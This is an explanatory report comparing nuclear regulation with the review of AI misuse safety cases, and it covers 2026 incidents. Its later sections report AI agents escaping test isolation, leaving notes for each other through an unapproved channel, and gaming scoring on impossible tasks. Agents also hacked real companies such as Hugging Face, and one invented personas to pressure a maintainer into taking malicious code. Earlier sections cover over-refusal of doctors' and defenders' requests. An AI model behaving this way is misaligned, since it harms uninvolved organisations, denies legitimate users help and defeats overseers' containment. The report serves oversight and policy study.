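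Safety and security can remain separate even within one organization. A single IAEA department covers both, but it publishes safety standards and security guidance in separate series. In 2023, five specialist committees and a commission worked on the safety standards, while one committee worked on the security guidance. A joint task force had outlined a merger of the two series in 2009, but it had still not happened by 2023. The advisers thought one process would probably be more effective and use fewer resources.

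Regulators also differ in how well they understand the problem. *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (IAEA, 2024) explains that IAEA review missions and training courses found that many authorities had different ideas about how to oversee the overlap and needed practical information. If a government merges two agencies without settling how to oversee the overlap, the merged agency won't know how to do it either.

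### Why nobody can simply compare the results

Serious events are too rare for a league table. Suppose a serious security failure happens once in every 1,000 reactor-years under split regulators. France has 57 power reactors, so in ten years it would expect 0.57 failures. The chance of having none at all is

e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

If a merged regulator halved the failure rate, the chance of a decade without a failure would rise to about 75%. Such a decade would therefore be likely under either system and would be little evidence of which was better. The rate is invented, but a lower one would make the comparison even harder.

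Secrecy also makes the count unreliable. Outsiders know about Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because the NRA published its findings, whereas the NRC does not name the plants whose guards lose a mock attack. The NRA also gave that rating soon after introducing a new way of inspecting plants, so Japan's poor record in 2021 may partly reflect better inspections.

Comparing a country before and after a merger doesn't isolate the merger's effect, because other things change at the same time. Japan set up the NRA while it was rewriting its safety rules and almost all its reactors were shut. Britain's merger came when governments were still strengthening security after September 11. Differences in police forces, ownership and the local threat of terrorism could also outweigh any effect of the regulator's structure.

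Measuring how information moves would be more practical. An auditor with the right clearance could sample security incidents and record how long each took to reach a safety specialist and then the head of the agency. Such an audit would produce figures like Japan's two delays, 120 days and 21 days. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, but a regulator has many small incidents for every large one. A government could collect the same figures from split regulators.

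### The case for two regulators

Security needs people who understand attackers, weapons and intelligence reports, and they may find it easier to build a career in an agency devoted to security. In a merged regulator, they are usually a small group among many engineers. Fuketa said that the NRA dealt mostly with safety cases and that he was surprised when a security incident received a raised rating, which would be unlikely to surprise the leaders of a separate security agency.

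The argument from skill has limits. Meserve had learned nuclear security on the job, and the Japanese commissioner Nobuhiko Ban had the impression that nobody had clearly defined expertise in it. If Ban is right, a separate agency might protect its specialists' status without making them more competent.

Links to the intelligence services are a better reason for separation. These services share secrets with people they trust, and they may trust a ministry official more than an independent commission that publishes most of its papers. But merged regulators get intelligence too, so this is a difference of degree.

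The strongest argument for two regulators may be that separation helps keep safety information open. Fuketa said officials who are unsure what to withhold find it easier to withhold everything. As a commissioner reviewing reactor designs, he had seen an electricity company black out more of its documents than necessary, apparently to save itself trouble. If security staff have a say over every safety document, this caution could spread, and operators of other plants might not learn about a faulty valve. A separate safety regulator can at least publish its own findings by default.

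Countries with two regulators still have to decide what to publish, however. Participants at the 2018 meeting heard that some countries require regulators to release a plant's preliminary safety report, which may describe the layout in enough detail to help an attacker. Someone has to read such a report with both safety and security in mind, so where there are two regulators, each must show the other its documents before publishing them. A safety regulator that skips this step may reveal more than it realises.

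Whether a country has one regulator or two, it needs rules about what staff must report and to whom. Andy Hall, another of the NRA's foreign advisers, suggested that operators should classify security incidents and report the more serious ones to the regulator within 24 hours. A government could set similar deadlines for security staff to report to the head of their agency, or for one agency to report to another. A deadline that covered only serious incidents would not have helped in the identity card case, because the security staff had decided that the incident wasn't serious.

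## What must a reviewer know to judge an AI misuse argument?

A nuclear regulator checking a plant's defences can start from the government's description of the attackers. Someone reviewing a developer's claim that people can't easily misuse its AI system has no such description. The reviewer must judge the system, its safeguards and the people who might abuse it, and much of the evidence belongs to the developer.

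### A published example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a misuse argument for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed limit, because it can't argue that the assistant is too weak to give such help.

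The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to evade. Threat experts write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask, or harmless substitutes if the real requests are too dangerous to hand out. Testers then try to get answers from the protected assistant. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The developer plots the number of requests each tester got answered against the time that tester spent.

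The testers' motives matter because a tester who owns shares in the company would gain from finding nothing. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to have no stake in the release and to earn more when they succeed. A separate group works out how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main results.

The next step turns the testers' results into an estimate of "uplift", the extra harm that people could do with the assistant's help. In simplified form:

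added risk = a × D × (P₁ − P₀)

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the expected harm from a successful one, P₁ is the chance of success with the protected assistant and P₀ is the chance without any assistant. Both chances depend on how long people are willing to keep trying. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 requests and can use ten a day. With the unprotected assistant, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds another 60 days, it takes 90, and anyone willing to spend only two months will not get all the answers.

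The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. The developer keeps testing after release, and if the forecast risk rises towards the limit, it has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit.

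The researchers call the uplift model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, and they describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary. For several claims in the argument, including the claim that the test requests are representative, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". A reviewer therefore has to judge the experts as well as the test results. Three of the six researchers worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one path among several.

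### Five claims about biological misuse

Suppose a developer argues that its assistant adds little to the risk of a biological attack. The argument can be divided into five claims:

| Claim | Expertise needed | Who holds the evidence | Dangerous to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives limited help | Laboratory biology, AI testing | Developer and outside testers | The tasks it helps with most, and its answers |
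| The safeguards hold | AI security | Developer and outside testers | Attacks that worked |
| Few capable people would try | Intelligence, policing, terrorism research | Governments, and the developer for its own users | How investigators identify suspects |
| The harm would be limited | Epidemiology, emergency planning | Health agencies and researchers | Gaps in detection or treatment |
| The developer would respond in time | Incident response, auditing | Developer | How long flaws stay open, and what monitoring misses |

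Even a biologist with full access to the system could miss part of what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that testing either alone would not reveal. The reviewer therefore also needs to know about biological tools that others make.

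Governments have the most to add to the claim about who would try, but developers have evidence too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious activity the company found among users of its Claude models over about eight months. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that five cases involved biological work that could have supported weapons development. One was a grant application, linked to a military research institute, for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had kept this researcher off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

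These cases fit poorly with the example by Clymer and colleagues, which assumes that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices, because the people Anthropic described included scientists and state-linked research groups. They do not disprove the assumption, since the research also had legitimate uses and the cases include only people Anthropic caught. But a reviewer would want to know how the developer had ruled out help to experts. Anthropic did not publish the institutions, countries or techniques, so only someone with access to the files could pursue the question.

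A developer's own tests of its safeguards can't show what a determined user would get from a competitor's model. In the chikungunya case, Business Standard reports that the user reached Claude through an intermediary service, which passed refused requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

No single kind of reviewer could check all five claims. An AI security specialist can judge whether the testers tried hard enough, but not how many people want to make a biological weapon. An intelligence analyst may know something about how many people want to, but not whether the assistant's advice would work in a laboratory. An epidemiologist could estimate the size of an outbreak, but might not know how quickly the developer shuts down a faulty product.

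A mistake in one claim can reverse the conclusion even if the others are right. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year, the assistant raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a success would kill 10,000 people. The added risk is:

10 × 10,000 × 0.002 = 200 expected deaths a year

If there is only one attempt a year, the figure falls to 20. With a limit of 100, the system fails in the first case and passes in the second, although its safeguards performed the same in both. These numbers are invented, but the real number of attempts would be very hard to estimate.

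The claims also have to fit together. Suppose one team finds that an attack would take four months to prepare, and another promises to correct any failure within one month. If a new model then cuts the preparation to three weeks, the response team can keep its promise and still be too late, much as the operator in the valve example could follow the approved route and then find that the key was at the guard post. Someone has to check that each team knows what the others are assuming.

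### Could a government define the attacker?

AI has no agreed equivalent of the state-defined design basis threat. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer assumes a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A nuclear operator free to define its own threat could assume a small group of poorly armed intruders and hire guards to match.

A government could change this with a policy that specifies the attackers' training, budget, numbers and access to laboratories. It could publish a general version of this description and give the details to cleared reviewers. It would also have to say who deals with more capable attackers, as it does for nuclear plants. If a foreign state's scientists are using an AI system, the developer can close their accounts, but someone else has to investigate their laboratory.

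Other differences are harder to remove. People who attack a nuclear plant have to reach a known site and risk being shot. People who want to misuse an AI system can try many times from anywhere and share whatever works, so one weakness may affect every copy of the product at once. On the other hand, an attacker who gets an answer from the system still has to do the physical work of making a weapon, which gives others a chance to intervene.

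AI products also change within weeks, and sometimes daily. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. The technology requires such quick fixes, and a regulator that insisted on approving each one would leave known weaknesses open in the meantime. The regulator could choose instead to allow routine fixes within agreed limits and require a new review before the developer adds a major capability or relaxes a safeguard. American nuclear plants already have to assess changes for conflicts between safety and security before making them.

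Policy also partly determines how much more an AI developer knows than its regulator. Nuclear operators usually know their own plants best, and regulators respond by hiring engineers and demanding documents. AI regulators could do the same, although Buhl and colleagues say that developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review safety cases. But even full access to a developer's files would leave some questions open, because AI developers discover much of what their systems can do by testing them.

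### Do AI safety cases deserve the name?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice's foundations. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers often justify using them by pointing to industries like this one. The paper argues that this justification fails if AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries rely on.

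Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas an established safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. AI developers, they say, tend to argue that a system is safe because testing found nothing seriously wrong. AI also lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive specific safety requirements.

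One reply is that the AI work is at an early stage. Buhl and colleagues offered their sketch as an illustration and did not claim it would be adequate for a real system. Another is that the misuse example includes repeated testing after release and a deadline for repairs. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certificate. This answers part of the complaint, but their example still takes the dangerous capability as given and adds protections around it. They mention removing dangerous material from the training data but consider how well that works an open question. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that developers can't completely design out knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

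Testing also deserves more weight in a misuse argument than the comparison with aircraft engines suggests. Engineers can calculate the load on a turbine blade, but they can't calculate what a clever attacker will try, which is why nuclear regulators stage mock attacks.

Feakins and colleagues note in passing that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and that moving from one to the other raises practical problems. This may be the most important point for choosing a reviewer, because someone trained on safety cases could find gaps in the logic of a misuse argument and still accept unrealistic assumptions about the attacker.

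### When safeguards block doctors and defenders

Misuse safeguards can also make people less safe, because a doctor and a poisoner may ask similar questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the Anthropic model refused some routine cases of rare metabolic disease and ordinary medical exam questions. These were unlike the dangerous content that Anthropic says its biology filter targets. The researchers could not tell from outside whether that filter or something else caused the refusals. Anthropic presumably could, which is a good reason to give a reviewer access to its records.

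People defending computer networks have the same problem. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend networks against professional attackers. Three AI models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to break into, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

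Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned a defensive role or authorisation, but 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed those words. Some suspicion may be justified, since attackers also claim to be authorised. A developer could avoid relying on such claims by verifying users' identities and giving approved researchers or security teams wider access.

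In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which were being tested with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

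The uplift formula counts only the harm that misuse adds, so it omits the harm of blocking legitimate requests. Suppose a stricter filter blocks 95 out of 100 malicious requests instead of 90, but also blocks 3% of a million legitimate requests instead of 1%. It stops five more malicious requests and 20,000 more legitimate ones. Whether the stricter filter is better depends on what the five malicious requests could have led to and what the blocked users do next. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research questions, treats it as an open question whether such filters prevent meaningful help to attackers or mainly obstruct research.

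*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh a request's possible harm against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. A reviewer could require similar figures for every major safeguard, and ask hospitals and security teams what happens when the system refuses to help.

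## Have tests for AI misuse caused accidents of their own?

AI developers sometimes switch off misuse safeguards to test how much a system could help a hacker, because the filters would otherwise make it refuse. In 2026, several of these tests reached uninvolved organisations. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems while attempting hacking exercises. Agents in a British government test tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code.

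### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI built the models and ran the test, so it alone was responsible for containing them. It put the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access, but left out the standard instructions for its products to stay within bounds, its cyber filters, and a second model that checks risky actions.

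OpenAI's technical report describes a series of missed warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff took the service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got out again through a weakness nobody had known about.

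Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for answers to the test. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found a way to cheat on any task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

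Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it published a notice on 16 July and reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

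Hugging Face experienced this accident at OpenAI as an attack. For several days it had to respond without knowing whether the incident was deliberate or accidental. European regulators expect nuclear plants to be able to respond under the same uncertainty.

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped training and running the research model that had done most of the damage. It is adding several independent layers of containment, monitoring agents' reasoning more closely and setting up a central incident team. The outside investigators had planned to spend two days at the company, but METR (2026) reports that OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them more complete records.

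### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest run dated from April. An outside security company, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular.

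Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring that protect its public products but kept the models' safety training. The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, in all four of its runs, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
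- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

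Six runs in 141,006 are hard to find by spot checks. If someone had read 1,000 of the records at random, the chance of picking at least one of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Checking the network would have been more effective, because any internet connection in a test that is supposed to be sealed off is a sign of trouble, whatever the agent is doing with it.

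Other developers had used the same environment. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case the next day. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Meta's model had exploited a weakness in another company's security. A source told Mann that the model had also made changes inside that company's systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta had not confirmed this fuller account, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

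In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found online. Google told the three companies but said nothing publicly until September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says Google confirmed the incident only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google hadn't announced it because Gemini had stopped itself and the safety checks had therefore worked. But Gemini stopped after it had entered the systems, so the containment had already failed.

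*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, attributes the problem to a single scenario in which the model helps a disloyal employee steal data from an invented company. Irregular had checked the invented name but missed a little-known website that used it. The environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, so a few agents targeted the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

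This explanation seems incomplete, because Anthropic's three incidents happened in three different scenarios and only one involved the shared name. The Record also points out that Irregular gave no total for the incidents, only terms such as "several" and "a handful". Irregular may be right that realistic tests sometimes need the internet because real attackers use it, but Anthropic and OpenAI both understood that these tests had no connection.

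### The British government's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gave AI agents internet access in a test comparing two simulated networks as targets for AI hackers. It tested seven models over 122 runs, let the agents download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

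In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. They found it through general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the test live. AISI published its account on 4 August. It now plans live monitoring and tighter network controls, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

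| Case | Protections removed | Route to the internet | Who noticed first | First intrusion to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Filters, standard instructions, action checks | Agents broke the isolation | Hugging Face | 10 days |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Filters, monitoring | Open by mistake | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Some safeguards | Open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI | Unclear |
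| Meta, with Irregular | Unclear | Open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, with Irregular | Unclear | Open by mistake | Unclear | About 4 months |
| AISI | Filters | Open on purpose | AISI | 10 days |

### Was divided responsibility to blame?

Only the Irregular cases divided the work of containment between a developer and an evaluator. Anthropic's instructions described a sealed environment, but Irregular ran an open one. As in the valve example, anyone who compared the two would have found the mistake. Anthropic listed checks that either company could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer.

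The companies also disagree about who is responsible for the failure. Meta pointed to Irregular, while Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during tests, a decision Meta could not easily blame on a contractor.

Divided responsibility can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both developer and evaluator. AISI also controlled its own network and chose to leave it open. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the internal service to communicate, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what this meant. Japan's nuclear regulator had the same problem with the borrowed identity card.

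Ordinary configuration errors explain the Irregular cases better. Without the open connection, the agents would have had to break out, as OpenAI's did, to reach those companies. Irregular adds that most leading models could have entered the site with the shared name because it was so poorly protected. Anthropic also considers its incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

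But a configuration error does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised a real company. The models' own behaviour mattered even more at OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for probing the systems around it, and that this probing became more common during one training run. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198.

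In AISI's tests, the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). This suggests that the choice of model mattered, but the runs were not independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the rules, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

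The open connection was therefore the main cause of the Irregular cases, and the division of work helps explain why nobody noticed it for months. In the other two cases, the agents were persistent and the organisation had underestimated them. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### What a joint review would have had to check

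The closest parallel in aviation is the test of anti-drone equipment that apparently set off false collision alarms near Washington. That test of a security measure also endangered people who had no part in it. The FAA was responsible for protecting the airliners and had warned about the danger beforehand, but nobody had a similar role for the companies that Irregular's tests reached.

The laptop ban reduced one risk but increased another, whereas in most of these AI accidents the added risk had no benefit. Irregular's tests would have measured the same skills without an internet connection. AISI did face a trade-off, because agents without internet access might look less capable than they are.

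A joint review would need someone who thinks about attackers and someone who thinks about ordinary mistakes. The incidents suggest what they should check:

| Question about the test plan | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can agents reach the internet, even through a shared service? | OpenAI's agents did |
| Do the instructions match the set-up and state its limits? | Anthropic's described a sealed environment, and AISI's had no rules for using the internet |
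| Does any invented name belong to somebody real? | Irregular's did |
| Can agents solve the task in the intended way? | Impossible tasks encouraged OpenAI's agents to cheat |
| Which protections does the test need to remove? | OpenAI removed more than its filters |
| Who is watching, and what would make them stop the test? | AISI had no live monitoring, and OpenAI carried on after an alert |
| Who will tell the people affected, and how soon? | Some companies did not hear for months |

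Some of these mistakes look harmless on their own. An invented company can share a real one's name without consequence if the agents have no internet access. Reviewers would have to check the name again before each run, because somebody may register it as a website in the meantime. That takes time, and Irregular says its customers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

The question about removing protections may be the most useful. A developer has to turn off the filters to measure hacking ability, but it may not need to leave out an instruction to stay within bounds. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic likewise thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had specified which systems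 were in scope.

Reviewers could have assumed that the isolation might fail and agreed in advance when to stop the test, even though no review could have listed the unknown weakness that let OpenAI's agents out in July. If the plan had required stopping whenever agents communicated through an unapproved channel, OpenAI would have had to stop the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

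## Who reviews evidence about AI misuse today?

Government bodies in Britain and the United States test whether AI systems could help attackers, but none of them can stop a developer from releasing a system. They depend on developers for access, and they publish only part of what they find. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to get a model taken off the market, but it has no intelligence service of its own to inform it about attackers. Some American states have passed audit laws, while the White House has relied on voluntary promises.

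### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. No Act of Parliament gives it powers over developers, so it relies on companies' agreement to test their models, sometimes before release. If it found a company's misuse safeguards were weak, it could tell the company and warn ministers, but it could not delay the model's release.

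The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Ministers changed the name to stress crime and national security, and announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's research laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Through these links, AISI's staff can ask people with classified knowledge what attackers are trying to do, but outsiders cannot tell how much the staff learn.

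Despite the new name, AISI also studies AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. In August 2026 it published an account of its own accident with such agents. It publishes research, testing methods and some results for particular models, but not everything developers show it.

### The American testing centre

The closest American equivalent is a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

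CAISSI also relies on voluntary agreements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these agreements let it evaluate models before release, mainly for risks involving hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported that companies including Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes.

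In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had built with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner might ask. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale keeps the questions secret because developers' models can learn a widely shared test, which would make the scores meaningless. The NRC's secrecy about guard positions has a different purpose, which is to protect a plant.

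CAISSI has few resources for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report that La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been running the centre.

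The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes other work, such as guidance for developers, but the public can no longer compare its findings about a model with the developer's own claims.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but now that the model reports have stopped, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did.

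### The NSA's classified test

In June 2026 Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, a leading role in assessing AI models' hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to develop a classified test within 60 days. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

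A developer can ask whether the order covers its model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. This early access is meant to let organisations such as infrastructure operators strengthen their defences before a wider release. These steps are voluntary, and the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release.

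Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme, but that the order lets the NSA's director decide which models enter a new one. The NSA also works with Anthropic, even though the defence secretary moved in March to remove the company from military work. The NSA may therefore have to assess models from a company whose products it wants to use.

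The White House finished the detailed framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", but no results have been made public to compare with his description.

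Some of this secrecy may be justified. A published test of hacking ability might show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous, and the columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that early knowledge of new capabilities could help American intelligence. But he also says a secret process does not inspire confidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The NRC had a similar role at Diablo Canyon, but objectors there could at least read redacted documents and go to court, whereas the executive order creates no enforceable rights.

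The classified test is also narrower than a review of a misuse argument, because it measures what a model can do and not whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it. The threshold defines which models need attention, but it does not define the attacker that a developer must be able to defend against, as an equivalent of the design basis threat would.

### How Anthropic built a filter from nuclear secrets

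The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on detecting people who use its Claude models to help design a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's staff could not know every warning sign because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. The NNSA had that knowledge but could not read Claude users' private conversations.

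According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment by trying to get dangerous answers. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories.

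To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to itself | Classified weapons knowledge | Users' conversations |
| Shared with the other | Warning signs, example prompts, corrections | Access to Claude, artificial prompts, the classifier's labels |

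Anthropic built the classifier from information that the NNSA had already decided it could share, so it can run on a company's ordinary computers. Similarly, TEPCO could have used batteries and compressed air at Fukushima without knowing the American attack scenarios that prompted these measures.

In preliminary tests, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and did not wrongly flag any harmless ones. All of its mistakes were therefore missed dangerous prompts, which makes it possible to work out what share of the test was dangerous:

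(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73, or 73%.

In real traffic, few people who ask about nuclear physics want to build a bomb, so the 96% figure is a poor guide to how often a flag would be correct. That depends mainly on how many harmless conversations the classifier flags.

The test is too small to measure that precisely. If it included 100 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. If that classifier then monitored 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones, it would flag about 300 of the harmless ones and nine or ten of the dangerous ones, and someone would have to sort through them all.

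Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, classified those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but professional testers may not write like a scientist trying to hide a weapons project.

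This division of labour also has weaknesses. The NNSA may have had to leave the most revealing warning signs off its list because they were too secret to share. Anthropic can't tell which dangerous questions the list misses because it isn't allowed to have the knowledge needed to judge. The NNSA can check the artificial prompts, but it has to rely on Anthropic to report how the classifier handles real users.

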